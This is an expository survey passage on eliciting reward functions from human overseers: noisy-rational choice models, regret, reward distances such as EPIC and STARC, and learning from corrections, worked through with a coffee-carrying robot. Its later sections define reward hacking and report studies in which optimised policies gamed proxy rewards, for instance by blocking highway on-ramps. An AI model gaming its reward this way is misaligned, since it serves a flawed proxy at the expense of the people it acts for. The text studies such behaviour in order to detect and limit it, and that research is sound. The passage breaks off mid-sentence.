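# Eliciting reward functions from human overseers, and whether corrections find the errors that matter

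## Reward functions and how human choices are read as evidence about them

A reward function assigns a number to a machine's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by acting and receiving scores, uses reward functions to define tasks, as do many methods for planning how a robot moves. Reward elicitation means finding out which reward function a person would want the machine to follow. She can try to write it down. She can also show the machine what to do, pick the better of two behaviours, push a robot's arm off its course or answer questions, and researchers have built methods that treat all of these as evidence about a function she never states.

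The *overseer* is the person whose wishes the machine should serve and who answers its questions. Her *intended reward* is the function that would score every behaviour according to what she wants, and nobody observes it directly. The machine instead uses a *proxy reward*, a function that somebody wrote or an algorithm learned. The main questions are how far the proxy departs from the intended reward and whether anyone can find out.

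### States, actions and features

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as an interaction between an agent and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a description of the present situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, which is a single number. The state must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions, and a *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

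The agent maximizes the total reward over the run, not the reward at the next step. In tasks without a natural end, later rewards count slightly less so that the total stays finite. Sutton and Barto hypothesize that maximizing total reward is enough to express anything people mean by a goal. This is a strong hypothesis, and most methods for learning rewards rely on it.

A designer could assign a separate number to every state and action, but most work on elicitation uses something more compact. It describes a trajectory by a few *features*, measurable aspects such as the time taken or the distance kept from an object, and gives each feature a weight:

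$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total amount of feature $i$ along it, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm carries coffee. The features that mattered were the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stayed. Each trajectory had 21 waypoints, and each feature was summed over them.

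*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defends the simple weighted sum with two arguments that go back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Sums keep the computation feasible, and a designer can build any nonlinearity into the features themselves. For example, if closeness to a laptop matters only within a hand's breadth, the feature can be "time spent within a hand's breadth". If the list of features is right, only the weights remain to be learned.

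### A robot that carries coffee

The running example in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) is a robot arm that brings a mug of coffee down from a cabinet to a table where someone is sitting. The robot doesn't know how she wants this done. A simpler version of the scene, with a laptop on the table, makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

The robot has two routes. The short one takes 10 units of time and passes over the laptop, for a closeness of 1. The long one takes 14 units and stays clear of the laptop, for a closeness of 0. Each unit of time reduces the reward by 1, and each unit of closeness reduces it by a penalty $p$ that only the overseer knows. The short route therefore has a reward of $-10 - p$ and the long route a reward of $-14$, so the long route is better whenever $p$ is above 4.

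How bad is it to take the wrong one? Write $J(\pi)$ for the total intended reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect, and $\pi^*$ for the best policy available. The *regret* of $\pi$ is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

which is the definition that Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use for the loss of a policy under a given reward. If the penalty is 10, the short route scores $-20$ against $-14$ for the long one, a regret of 6. If the penalty is 2, the short route is best and has no regret at all, while the long route has a regret of 2. Regret needs the intended reward for its calculation, so no robot in a real kitchen can compute its own. Experimenters can compute it in simulation, because there they have chosen the intended reward themselves.

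### Why people find rewards hard to write

The coffee scene has two weights. Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why asking an overseer to state such weights directly tends to go badly.

People can usually say which of two outcomes they prefer, but they find it very hard to say by how much, and a reward function has to specify that. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a total reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash $-50$. These outcomes are easy to rank. But a style of driving that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so under this reward function reckless driving beats staying parked. If a crash is $-100$ instead, the expected reward drops to $-1$ and the car should stay parked. The ranking of the three outcomes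 is the same in both cases, but the best behaviour depends on the exact crash penalty, a number few people could defend.

Specifying a reward function is also hard because there are so many situations to cover. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, two servers shared three units of computing resource under changing demand. Even that small problem had 90 states and 10 actions, so a complete reward function needed 900 entries. Features reduce the number of values to specify, since one weight covers every situation in which the feature appears, but that weight then has to be right in all of them, including those the overseer never pictured.

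The remaining reason is that people who score states tend to confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A state can be good in itself or good because it leads to other good states. For example, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty, so water matters only as a means to food. If a designer gives the same reward for "hungry but not thirsty" as for "fed", the agent's best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. The study found that 53% of the practitioners wrote reward functions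 whose best policy was not the one they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a habit of scoring each state and action by how good it looked next to the others, whereas the algorithms add rewards up over time. The study was small and used one toy task, but the participants were experts, and it is hard to see why laypeople in a real kitchen would do better.

Experts don't have much of a method either. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Three years later, Shi and Knox still describe reward design as a craft largely confined to experts.

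### From choices to probabilities

Choosing between options is easier than scoring them. An overseer who has no idea whether the closeness penalty is 7 or 9 can still choose between two routes. To learn from her choice, the robot needs a model of how that choice depends on her reward function. The model has to allow for mistakes, since people misjudge, get distracted or press the wrong button.

The standard choice is the *noisy-rational model*, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. If the overseer picks from a set of options $C$, the probability that she picks option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(c))$. Written out in full:

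$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, she picks the best option more often, and in the limit she never errs. In between, she rarely picks a much worse option but chooses almost at random between two that are nearly equal. People also find close comparisons hard in practice. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which no one could answer confidently.

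With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)])}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with "playing strengths" in place of rewards, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Developers now also use it to train reward models on people's judgements of chatbot answers.

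Only the difference $R(A) - R(B)$ enters the formula, so choices of this kind can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every trajectory. They also can't reveal the scale of the reward, because $\beta$ always multiplies it. An overseer with weights twice as large and half the reliability would make each choice with the same probability. The learner therefore has to fix the scale. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, while in the coffee scene the time penalty is set to 1 and everything else is measured against it. Shi and Knox can ignore the scale because they assume answers without noise, in which case only the direction of the weight vector affects which option wins.

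Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the exponential form of the noisy-rational model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose all we know about a person is that her choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best available. Of all the patterns of choice that fit, the noisy-rational one has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond that fact. It is therefore a reasonable default for someone about whom little is known, but it is not an empirical finding, and people depart from it in systematic ways.

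### One answer, worked through

Suppose the robot considers two possible penalties for closeness, 2 and 10, and assigns each a probability of 1/2. These two make up its *hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions it can consider. The robot shows the overseer both routes, and she picks the long one. With $\beta = 1$, how much should the robot change these probabilities?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. The new probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis were true:

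$$P(w \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid w)\,P(w)$$

| Closeness penalty | Reward, short route | Reward, long route | Chance she picks the long route | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12 | −14 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −20 | −14 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

If the penalty were 2, the long route would be worse by 2, and she would pick it only by mistake, with a probability of $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$. If the penalty were 10, the long route would be better by 6, and she would pick it almost always. Her choice of the long route is therefore about 8.4 times as likely under a penalty of 10 as under a penalty of 2, and it raises the probability that the penalty is 10 from 0.5 to about 0.89.

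Some doubt remains because she may have chosen by mistake. If she had picked the short route instead, almost no doubt would remain. Someone with a penalty of 10 would give up 6 units of reward by taking that route, so the probability that her penalty is 10 would fall to about 0.003. The same query can therefore give strong or weaker evidence, depending on which route she picks.

The result also depends on assumptions that the overseer never sees. If we assume she is much less reliable, with $\beta = 0.1$, her choice of the long route raises the probability that the penalty is 10 only to 0.59. If we keep $\beta$ at 1 but set the prior probability of that penalty to 0.1, her choice raises it to 0.48.

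Before the query, the long route had an expected regret of 1 (an even chance of losing 2), compared with 3 for the short route, so the robot would have taken the long route. After she picks the long route, the robot still takes it, and the expected regret falls to about 0.21. If she had picked the short route, the robot would have switched. Regan and Boutilier built a method that chooses queries using worst-case regret rather than expected regret.

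Further answers multiply in the same way. If she picks the long route a second time, the probability of 10 rises to about 0.99, assuming the two answers are independent given her reward. Jeon and colleagues make that assumption when they combine several pieces of evidence, but it would fail if an overseer repeated her first answer out of habit. The formula would count the repeated answer as a second observation, although it adds no new information.

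With more than a few weights, there are too many hypotheses to list in a table, so researchers treat the belief as a distribution over a continuous space and approximate it. Merker and colleagues, for instance, sample weight vectors in proportion to their probability and fit a bell-shaped distribution to the samples.

### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices from different sets

So far the overseer has answered a *comparison*, in which the robot shows two trajectories and she picks one. In a *demonstration* she performs the task herself, for example by guiding the robot's arm through the motion. Jeon and colleagues argue that the two are the same kind of evidence and differ in the set of options she chooses from.

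Their scheme has two parts. The first is the set of options the person chose from, whether or not anyone showed them to her. The second is a *grounding*, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can score it. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on display. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories she could have performed, and the one she performed is treated as a noisy-rational choice among them. The grounding is trivial in both cases because the options are already trajectories.

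The scheme is especially useful for less obvious signals. Someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen between switching it off and letting it run. The scheme treats the first option as "whatever the robot had done so far, then standing still", and the second as the trajectory it was about to complete. The robot can then infer that standing still had the higher intended reward. Jeon and colleagues fit corrections, spoken instructions and even hand-written reward functions into the same form. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme to model four types of feedback.

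How much a choice reveals about the reward function depends on the set of options it was made from. Suppose the kitchen example also had a middle route, which takes 11 units of time with a closeness of 0.5, and the overseer carries the coffee herself by the long route. If she never errs, her choice shows that the long route beats the short one, so the penalty is at least 4, and that it beats the middle one, so the penalty is at least 6. A comparison of the long and short routes would give only the first bound. Under the noisy-rational model with $\beta = 1$, the demonstration raises the probability of a penalty of 10 to 0.93, against 0.89 for the comparison.

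But the robot has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. Suppose the true penalty is 5. The overseer prefers the middle route, but a chair blocks it, so she takes the long one. A robot that did not detect the chair concludes that the penalty is at least 6. Her choice was reasonable and the robot applied the formula correctly, but it used the wrong set of options. A comparison avoids this risk because the overseer and the robot can both see the options.

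A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Demonstrations carry more, but they do not always show what people want. Many people cannot steer a robot arm with seven joints well enough to demonstrate the motion they have in mind, and there is evidence that people want an automated car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

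Larian and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small simulated world by the size of the region of possible weights that remained consistent with the feedback. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region. With unlimited feedback, the order reversed and comparisons left the smallest, because comparisons can involve routes that nobody would ever demonstrate. In the coffee scene, the overseer's demonstrations reveal only that her favourite route beats the rest, however many she gives. But if she compares the short route with an aimless detour that takes 19 units of time and avoids the laptop, her choice shows whether the penalty is above or below 9.

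This suggests starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons. Jeon and colleagues find that this order works best when they let a simulated robot pick the type of feedback it expects to learn most from, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove a version of this result for their own method. Merker and colleagues also begin with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons.

Both kinds of evidence are limited by the environment where the overseer gives them. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can be consistent with several reward functions. In a kitchen with only the original two routes, an overseer who never errs gives the same answer whether her penalty is 5 or 50. Distinguishing these penalties requires a different kitchen with a longer way around.

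## Which errors in a reward function matter

Learned reward functions are almost never exactly right, but many of their errors do no harm. Suppose the true closeness penalty in the coffee scene is 10, so that the long route has an intended reward of $-14$ and the short one $-20$. A robot that has learned a penalty of 5 scores the short route at $-15$ and takes the long one, so its regret is 0 even though its penalty is half the true one. A robot that has learned a penalty of 3.9 scores the short route at $-13.9$ and takes it, so its regret is 6. The robot's choice changes at a penalty of 4, which equals the extra time the long route takes.

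Now the robot moves to a kitchen where the long route takes 18 units of time instead of 14, so the penalty at which it switches routes is 8. The long route is still better under the true reward function, at $-18$ against $-20$, but the robot with the learned penalty of 5 takes the short one and has a regret of 2. Its reward function has the same error as before, but the error made no difference in the first kitchen.

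An error in a reward function therefore *matters* if it changes the policy the machine chooses and so causes regret in a situation the machine will meet. If there are two routes and the detour takes $d$ extra units of time, the error matters when $d$ lies between the learned penalty and the true one. The regret is then the gap between $d$ and the true penalty. The table gives the regret for a true penalty of 10.

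| Learned penalty | Detour costs 4 | Detour costs 8 | Detour costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A penalty that is too high can also do harm. In the last row, the robot makes a detour of 15 to avoid closeness with a true penalty of only 10. More routes also create more switches. If the first kitchen also has the middle route, which takes 11 units of time and has a closeness of 0.5, a robot with the learned penalty of 5 scores that route at $-13.5$ and prefers it to the long one. The middle route's true reward is $-16$, so the regret is 2, although the same penalty had looked safe in this kitchen before the route was added.

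### Error in the weights and error on the data

Penalties of 3.9 and 4.1 are about equally far from 10, yet in the first kitchen one leads to a regret of 6 and the other to none. Straight-line distance between reward functions can mislead much more than this, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand puts it far from the original but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. If a reward function is close to zero everywhere, flipping its sign gives one that is very close to the original but ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order.

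Average error on test data is not a much better guide to regret. Suppose a robot chooses among 1,000 routes, the best of which has a true reward of $-14$. One proxy scores every route 3 too low. Its average error is 3, but its regret is 0 because the robot still picks the best route. Another proxy is exactly right about 999 routes but scores the last one at $-10$ when its true reward is $-30$. Its average error is 0.02, but the robot takes that route and has a regret of 16.

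A more direct test, and the usual one, is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour. But this only shows what the policy does in the test environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. The test can also make a good reward function look bad when policy training fails.

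In language model training, a reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy values, training with the more accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate one. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model currently produces, which leaves little to learn from. The problem slows training but doesn't make the wrong policy optimal. It is still another reason not to judge a reward function by its accuracy alone.

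### Changes that never alter the best policy

Some differences between two reward functions are harmless in every environment. One is positive scaling: doubling all rewards doubles the total for every policy and leaves their order alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious one, *potential-based shaping*. A designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

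$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count less.

In the kitchen, the potential could be minus the distance to the table. Without discounting, each step towards the table then earns a bonus, and each step away incurs an equal penalty. If the cabinet is 3 metres from the table, every route from the cabinet to the table gains 3 in total, so the best route stays the best. It also stays the best with discounting, because the middle terms still cancel, the last term shrinks to zero over a long run, and the remaining term depends only on where the robot started.

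The result would be different if the designer gave a bonus for steps forward but forgot the penalty for steps back. The robot could then rock back and forth in front of the table and collect bonuses indefinitely. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to additions that do not come from a potential. They also prove that only additions that come from a potential are safe when the designer knows nothing more about the environment, because any other addition can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

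*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one more kind of change to a reward function, which is possible when the environment is known. Suppose the robot puts a mug down upright nine times in ten and spills it one time in ten. Lowering the reward for an upright mug by 1 and raising the reward for a spill by 9 doesn't change the action's expected reward or the best policy, even though the new reward function looks absurd. With a better gripper that spills one time in twenty, the two changes would no longer cancel out. Rewards for events that cannot happen can take any value, as long as the events remain impossible.

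These cases show why a learner often doesn't need to find the true reward function. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the evidence lead to the same outcome in the intended use. In the first kitchen, with two routes, every penalty above 4 leads to the long route, so asking the overseer which of them is hers would waste her time. Some rules for choosing queries target regret for this reason. But whether the ambiguity is harmless depends on the intended use, and in the second kitchen the same question is worth asking.

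### What EPIC and STARC need to know

A useful distance between reward functions should ignore the harmless differences and register the others. Gleave and colleagues built the first such measure that requires no training of policies, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It works in two steps. The first removes any shaping by rewriting the reward for each transition, that is, each move from a state $s$ by an action $a$ to a next state $s'$:

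$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for a move out of state $x$ when the action and next state are drawn at random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m(x)$ over randomly drawn states. Adding a potential to $R$ also changes these averages, so that the last three terms cancel the potential. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewritten rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by harmless changes and 1 for exact opposites.

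EPIC requires no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, so the distance can bound regret even in environments nobody has tried. But the bound is only useful if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the resulting policies will make. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward function called Mirage, identical to the true one except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage had a distance of 0.017 from the true reward when measured on transitions from random movement, compared with 0.069 for a reward function learned from comparisons. Yet the agent trained on Mirage scored $-30.4$, against $-5.6$ for the agent trained on the learned reward. When the coverage distribution mixed random movement with an expert's runs, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

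Broad coverage also has a drawback, because EPIC's first step evaluates rewards for transitions that may be physically impossible, such as a mug that jumps across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function will be inaccurate on such transitions, since its training data included nothing like them. The paper proposes a distance called DARD that stays closer to transitions the environment allows.

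STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances, goes further in that direction. It uses the environment's dynamics to remove both shaping and the kind of change in the spilled-mug example, then divides out the scale and measures what is left. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike, and that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. EPIC lacks the lower bound, so two rewards can be some way apart under EPIC and still be interchangeable.

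The coffee scene shows how STARC distance depends on the environment. With two routes, the distance between penalties of 5 and 10 is zero in the first kitchen, where the long route is better under both penalties, and the maximum possible in the second, where the better route depends on the penalty. Both distances are correct, but the zero in the first kitchen doesn't show that the choice of penalty will be harmless if the robot is moved.

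In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a comparable version of STARC correlated with regret somewhat better (0.856) than EPIC (0.778) or DARD (0.782). In a simulated robot arm with continuous motion, STARC ranked five reward functions correctly, but sampling noise made the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it about 0.9 instead of 0.

STARC can work from samples of the dynamics, but it also needs value functions, which estimate the total reward to expect from each state. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue that computing these can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances are supposed to avoid. EPIC and DARD need less computation but do badly when the data cover few of the possible transitions. For example, a grid of 100 squares has at least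 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a variant, SRRD, that handles such gaps better.

The distance between a learned reward and the true one, like regret, can be computed only where the true reward is known, as in a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest group that agrees. Such agreement seems to be limited evidence of accuracy, because methods that learned from the same overseer in the same setting can easily share a mistake. Testing a finished specification therefore requires another way to work without the true reward.

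### Why optimisation finds overvalued behaviour

A proxy can score a route too low or too high, and the two errors don't do equal damage. If it scores a route too low, the robot avoids that route, which matters only if the route was among the best. If it scores a bad route too high, the robot takes it, as happened with the single wrong score among the 1,000 routes above. The policy with the highest proxy reward ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high, and the more policies an algorithm searches, the more likely it is to find one with a huge error.

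Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, or reward gaming: behaviour that does well by the proxy and badly by the intended reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

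where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two functions. In other words, some step that improves the proxy makes things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair, because the robot never prefers a plan that cleans fewer rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms together. Rounding can also make a pair hackable. A proxy that values every room at 1 is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning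 the kitchen alone.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but policies can also involve chance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that when such policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is indifferent between all policies. The kitchen with three routes shows why. Penalties of 10 and 7 both rank the long route first, the middle one second and the short one last. With a penalty of 10, a robot that takes the long route three times in four and the short route otherwise averages $-15.5$, better than the middle route's $-16$. With a penalty of 7 it averages $-14.75$, worse than the middle route's $-14.5$. The two rewards are hackable because they disagree about whether this mixed policy is better than the middle route.

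But this does no harm here, because the best policy under either penalty is the long route, and a robot that finds it has no regret. Hackability is therefore a much broader category than errors that matter, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict. Although an unhackable proxy is guaranteed to be safe, a proxy may be hackable and never cause trouble. The theorem still shows that a designer cannot leave out some details and get a proxy that is safe however the machine optimises it.

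Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers trust a proxy because it tracks what they want under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy *correlated* if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a *reference policy*, such as typical human driving, visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

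This threshold is easier to meet than zero regret. If the reference policy uses the long and short routes equally often, its true average is $-17$. The robot that learned a penalty of 5 and took the middle route earned $-16$, which is above that average, so it has not hacked its reward even though it has a regret of 2. The definition is also less strict than the one by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition to state a guarantee for proxies repaired with feedback.

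Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among human drivers, the true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway drove fast while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the optimised policy did worse than the reference policy. The table gives median true rewards; higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

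| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy, kept near reference | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

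The fourth column shows a remedy that follows from the definition. If the correlation holds only where the reference policy goes, the new policy should not stray too far from there. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on $\chi^2$, a measure of how much more often the new policy visits certain states and actions than the reference policy does. They prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

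$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.14 standard deviations. If the policy moves further for the same proxy gain, to a $\chi^2$ of 9, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the true reward rises.

A policy can avoid reward hacking and still incur regret. In the pandemic row, the penalized policy beat the reference policy but gained only about a tenth as much as a policy trained on the true reward.

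The guarantee also excludes any policy that enters states the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained by the earlier method still entered such states, because the network that estimated the difference in visits had received too little training. Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward function compatible with the stated correlation, and it achieved better worst-case results than the earlier method. In traffic and pandemic tests with 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each level of correlation, it also had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included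 other features. Both methods need a value for $r$, which is unknown in practice. Liu and colleagues try several values and keep the one with the best worst-case result, while the earlier work used the setting that scored best on the true reward.

### Severe errors, frequent errors and who judges them

Whether a frequent small error is worse than a rare large one depends on whether we measure expected or worst-case regret. Suppose one robot meets the second kitchen in one home out of ten, with a regret of 2 each time, for an average of 0.2. Another robot has an error that shows up in one home out of a thousand, where it carries hot coffee over a sleeping baby, with a regret of 100, for an average of 0.1. The second robot has half the expected regret of the first but fifty times the worst-case regret.

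If 100 accurately reflects how bad the overseer considers the second case, the average already includes its severity, and giving it extra weight would count it twice. The better argument for looking at the worst case is that nobody has good data on events that happen in one home out of a thousand. If the true rate is three in a thousand, the second robot also has the higher average. The penalty for a disaster the overseer has never pictured is also likely to be among the least reliable numbers in the reward function.

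Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest two ways to soften their definition, one for each of these considerations. The first counts a wrong ranking only if the true values of the two policies differ by more than some threshold. The second weights wrong rankings by how likely the machine is to come across the policies in training. STARC handles size differently, by measuring regret as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. This makes the regret of 6 in the first kitchen and the regret of 2 in the second equally bad, since the robot took the worse of two routes both times. STARC divides by the gap because raw regret depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward. That is fair when comparing different people's rewards, but one overseer has one scale, and she would surely want to know that one mistake is three times as bad as the other.

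Someone has to set the threshold. Regret is calculated from the overseer's intended reward, so formally the judgement is hers. In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, the researchers took her place, and their choices are open to dispute. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward includes the political cost of restrictions and the proxy omits it. A health official who thinks political cost should play no part would treat the proxy as the true reward and consider the "hacking" policy sound. In the insulin simulation, the proxy gives priority to saving money and the true reward to the patient's health. A patient would agree with those labels, but some of the people who pay for insulin might not.

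The traffic reward adds up everyone's minutes of delay, so an hour's wait for one driver on a ramp counts the same as a minute's delay for each of sixty drivers on the highway. Someone who thinks the hour's wait is worse needs a different reward function, and different errors would be severe under that function. The driver on the ramp is usually not the overseer, and his wait adds to her regret only to the extent that she gives it weight.

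## Corrections, and what must hold for them to reveal an error

An error that matters changes what the machine does, so someone watching the machine has a chance to catch it. When the robot carries coffee over the laptop, the overseer can push its arm aside. Her push is a *correction*, a change she makes to behaviour the robot has shown or begun. She doesn't have to write anything down or imagine situations in advance, and she acts only when something bothers her. If corrections reliably identified the errors that cause regret, she could leave the harmless ones alone.

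### Corrections, demonstrations and comparisons

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) distinguish corrections from demonstrations and comparisons. In a correction, the robot acts by itself and the person changes only part of its motion. Their robot accepts demonstrations and corrections whenever the person offers them, and it can also ask for rankings.

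A robot could also ask for corrections. In a *correction query*, it shows the overseer some behaviour, perhaps in simulation, and asks her to change whatever is wrong. A correction is *unsolicited* when she steps in without being asked.

| Feedback | Who starts it | What she responds to | Who supplies the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited correction | Overseer | What the robot happens to be doing | Overseer |
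| Correction query | Robot | Behaviour the robot chose to show | Overseer |
| Fresh demonstration | Either | Nothing, she starts from scratch | Overseer |
| Comparison | Usually the robot | Two behaviours the robot chose to show | Robot |

An unsolicited correction shows that something bothered the overseer enough for her to act. A correction made in response to a query is weaker evidence of that, since she may change some detail merely because the robot asked. But if she answers "no change", that at least shows she looked. Without a query, her silence could mean either approval or inattention.

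Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person who demonstrates a task again from the start may never reach the state in which the machine went wrong. If a robot mishandled a cup that had begun to tip, a new demonstration in which the cup stays upright doesn't show what the robot should have done. Amin et al. therefore have the person take over from the state where the mistake occurred.

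### From a push to new weights

A push lasts a moment, but the reward function scores whole trajectories. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, bridge this gap in two steps. The robot first bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It then compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

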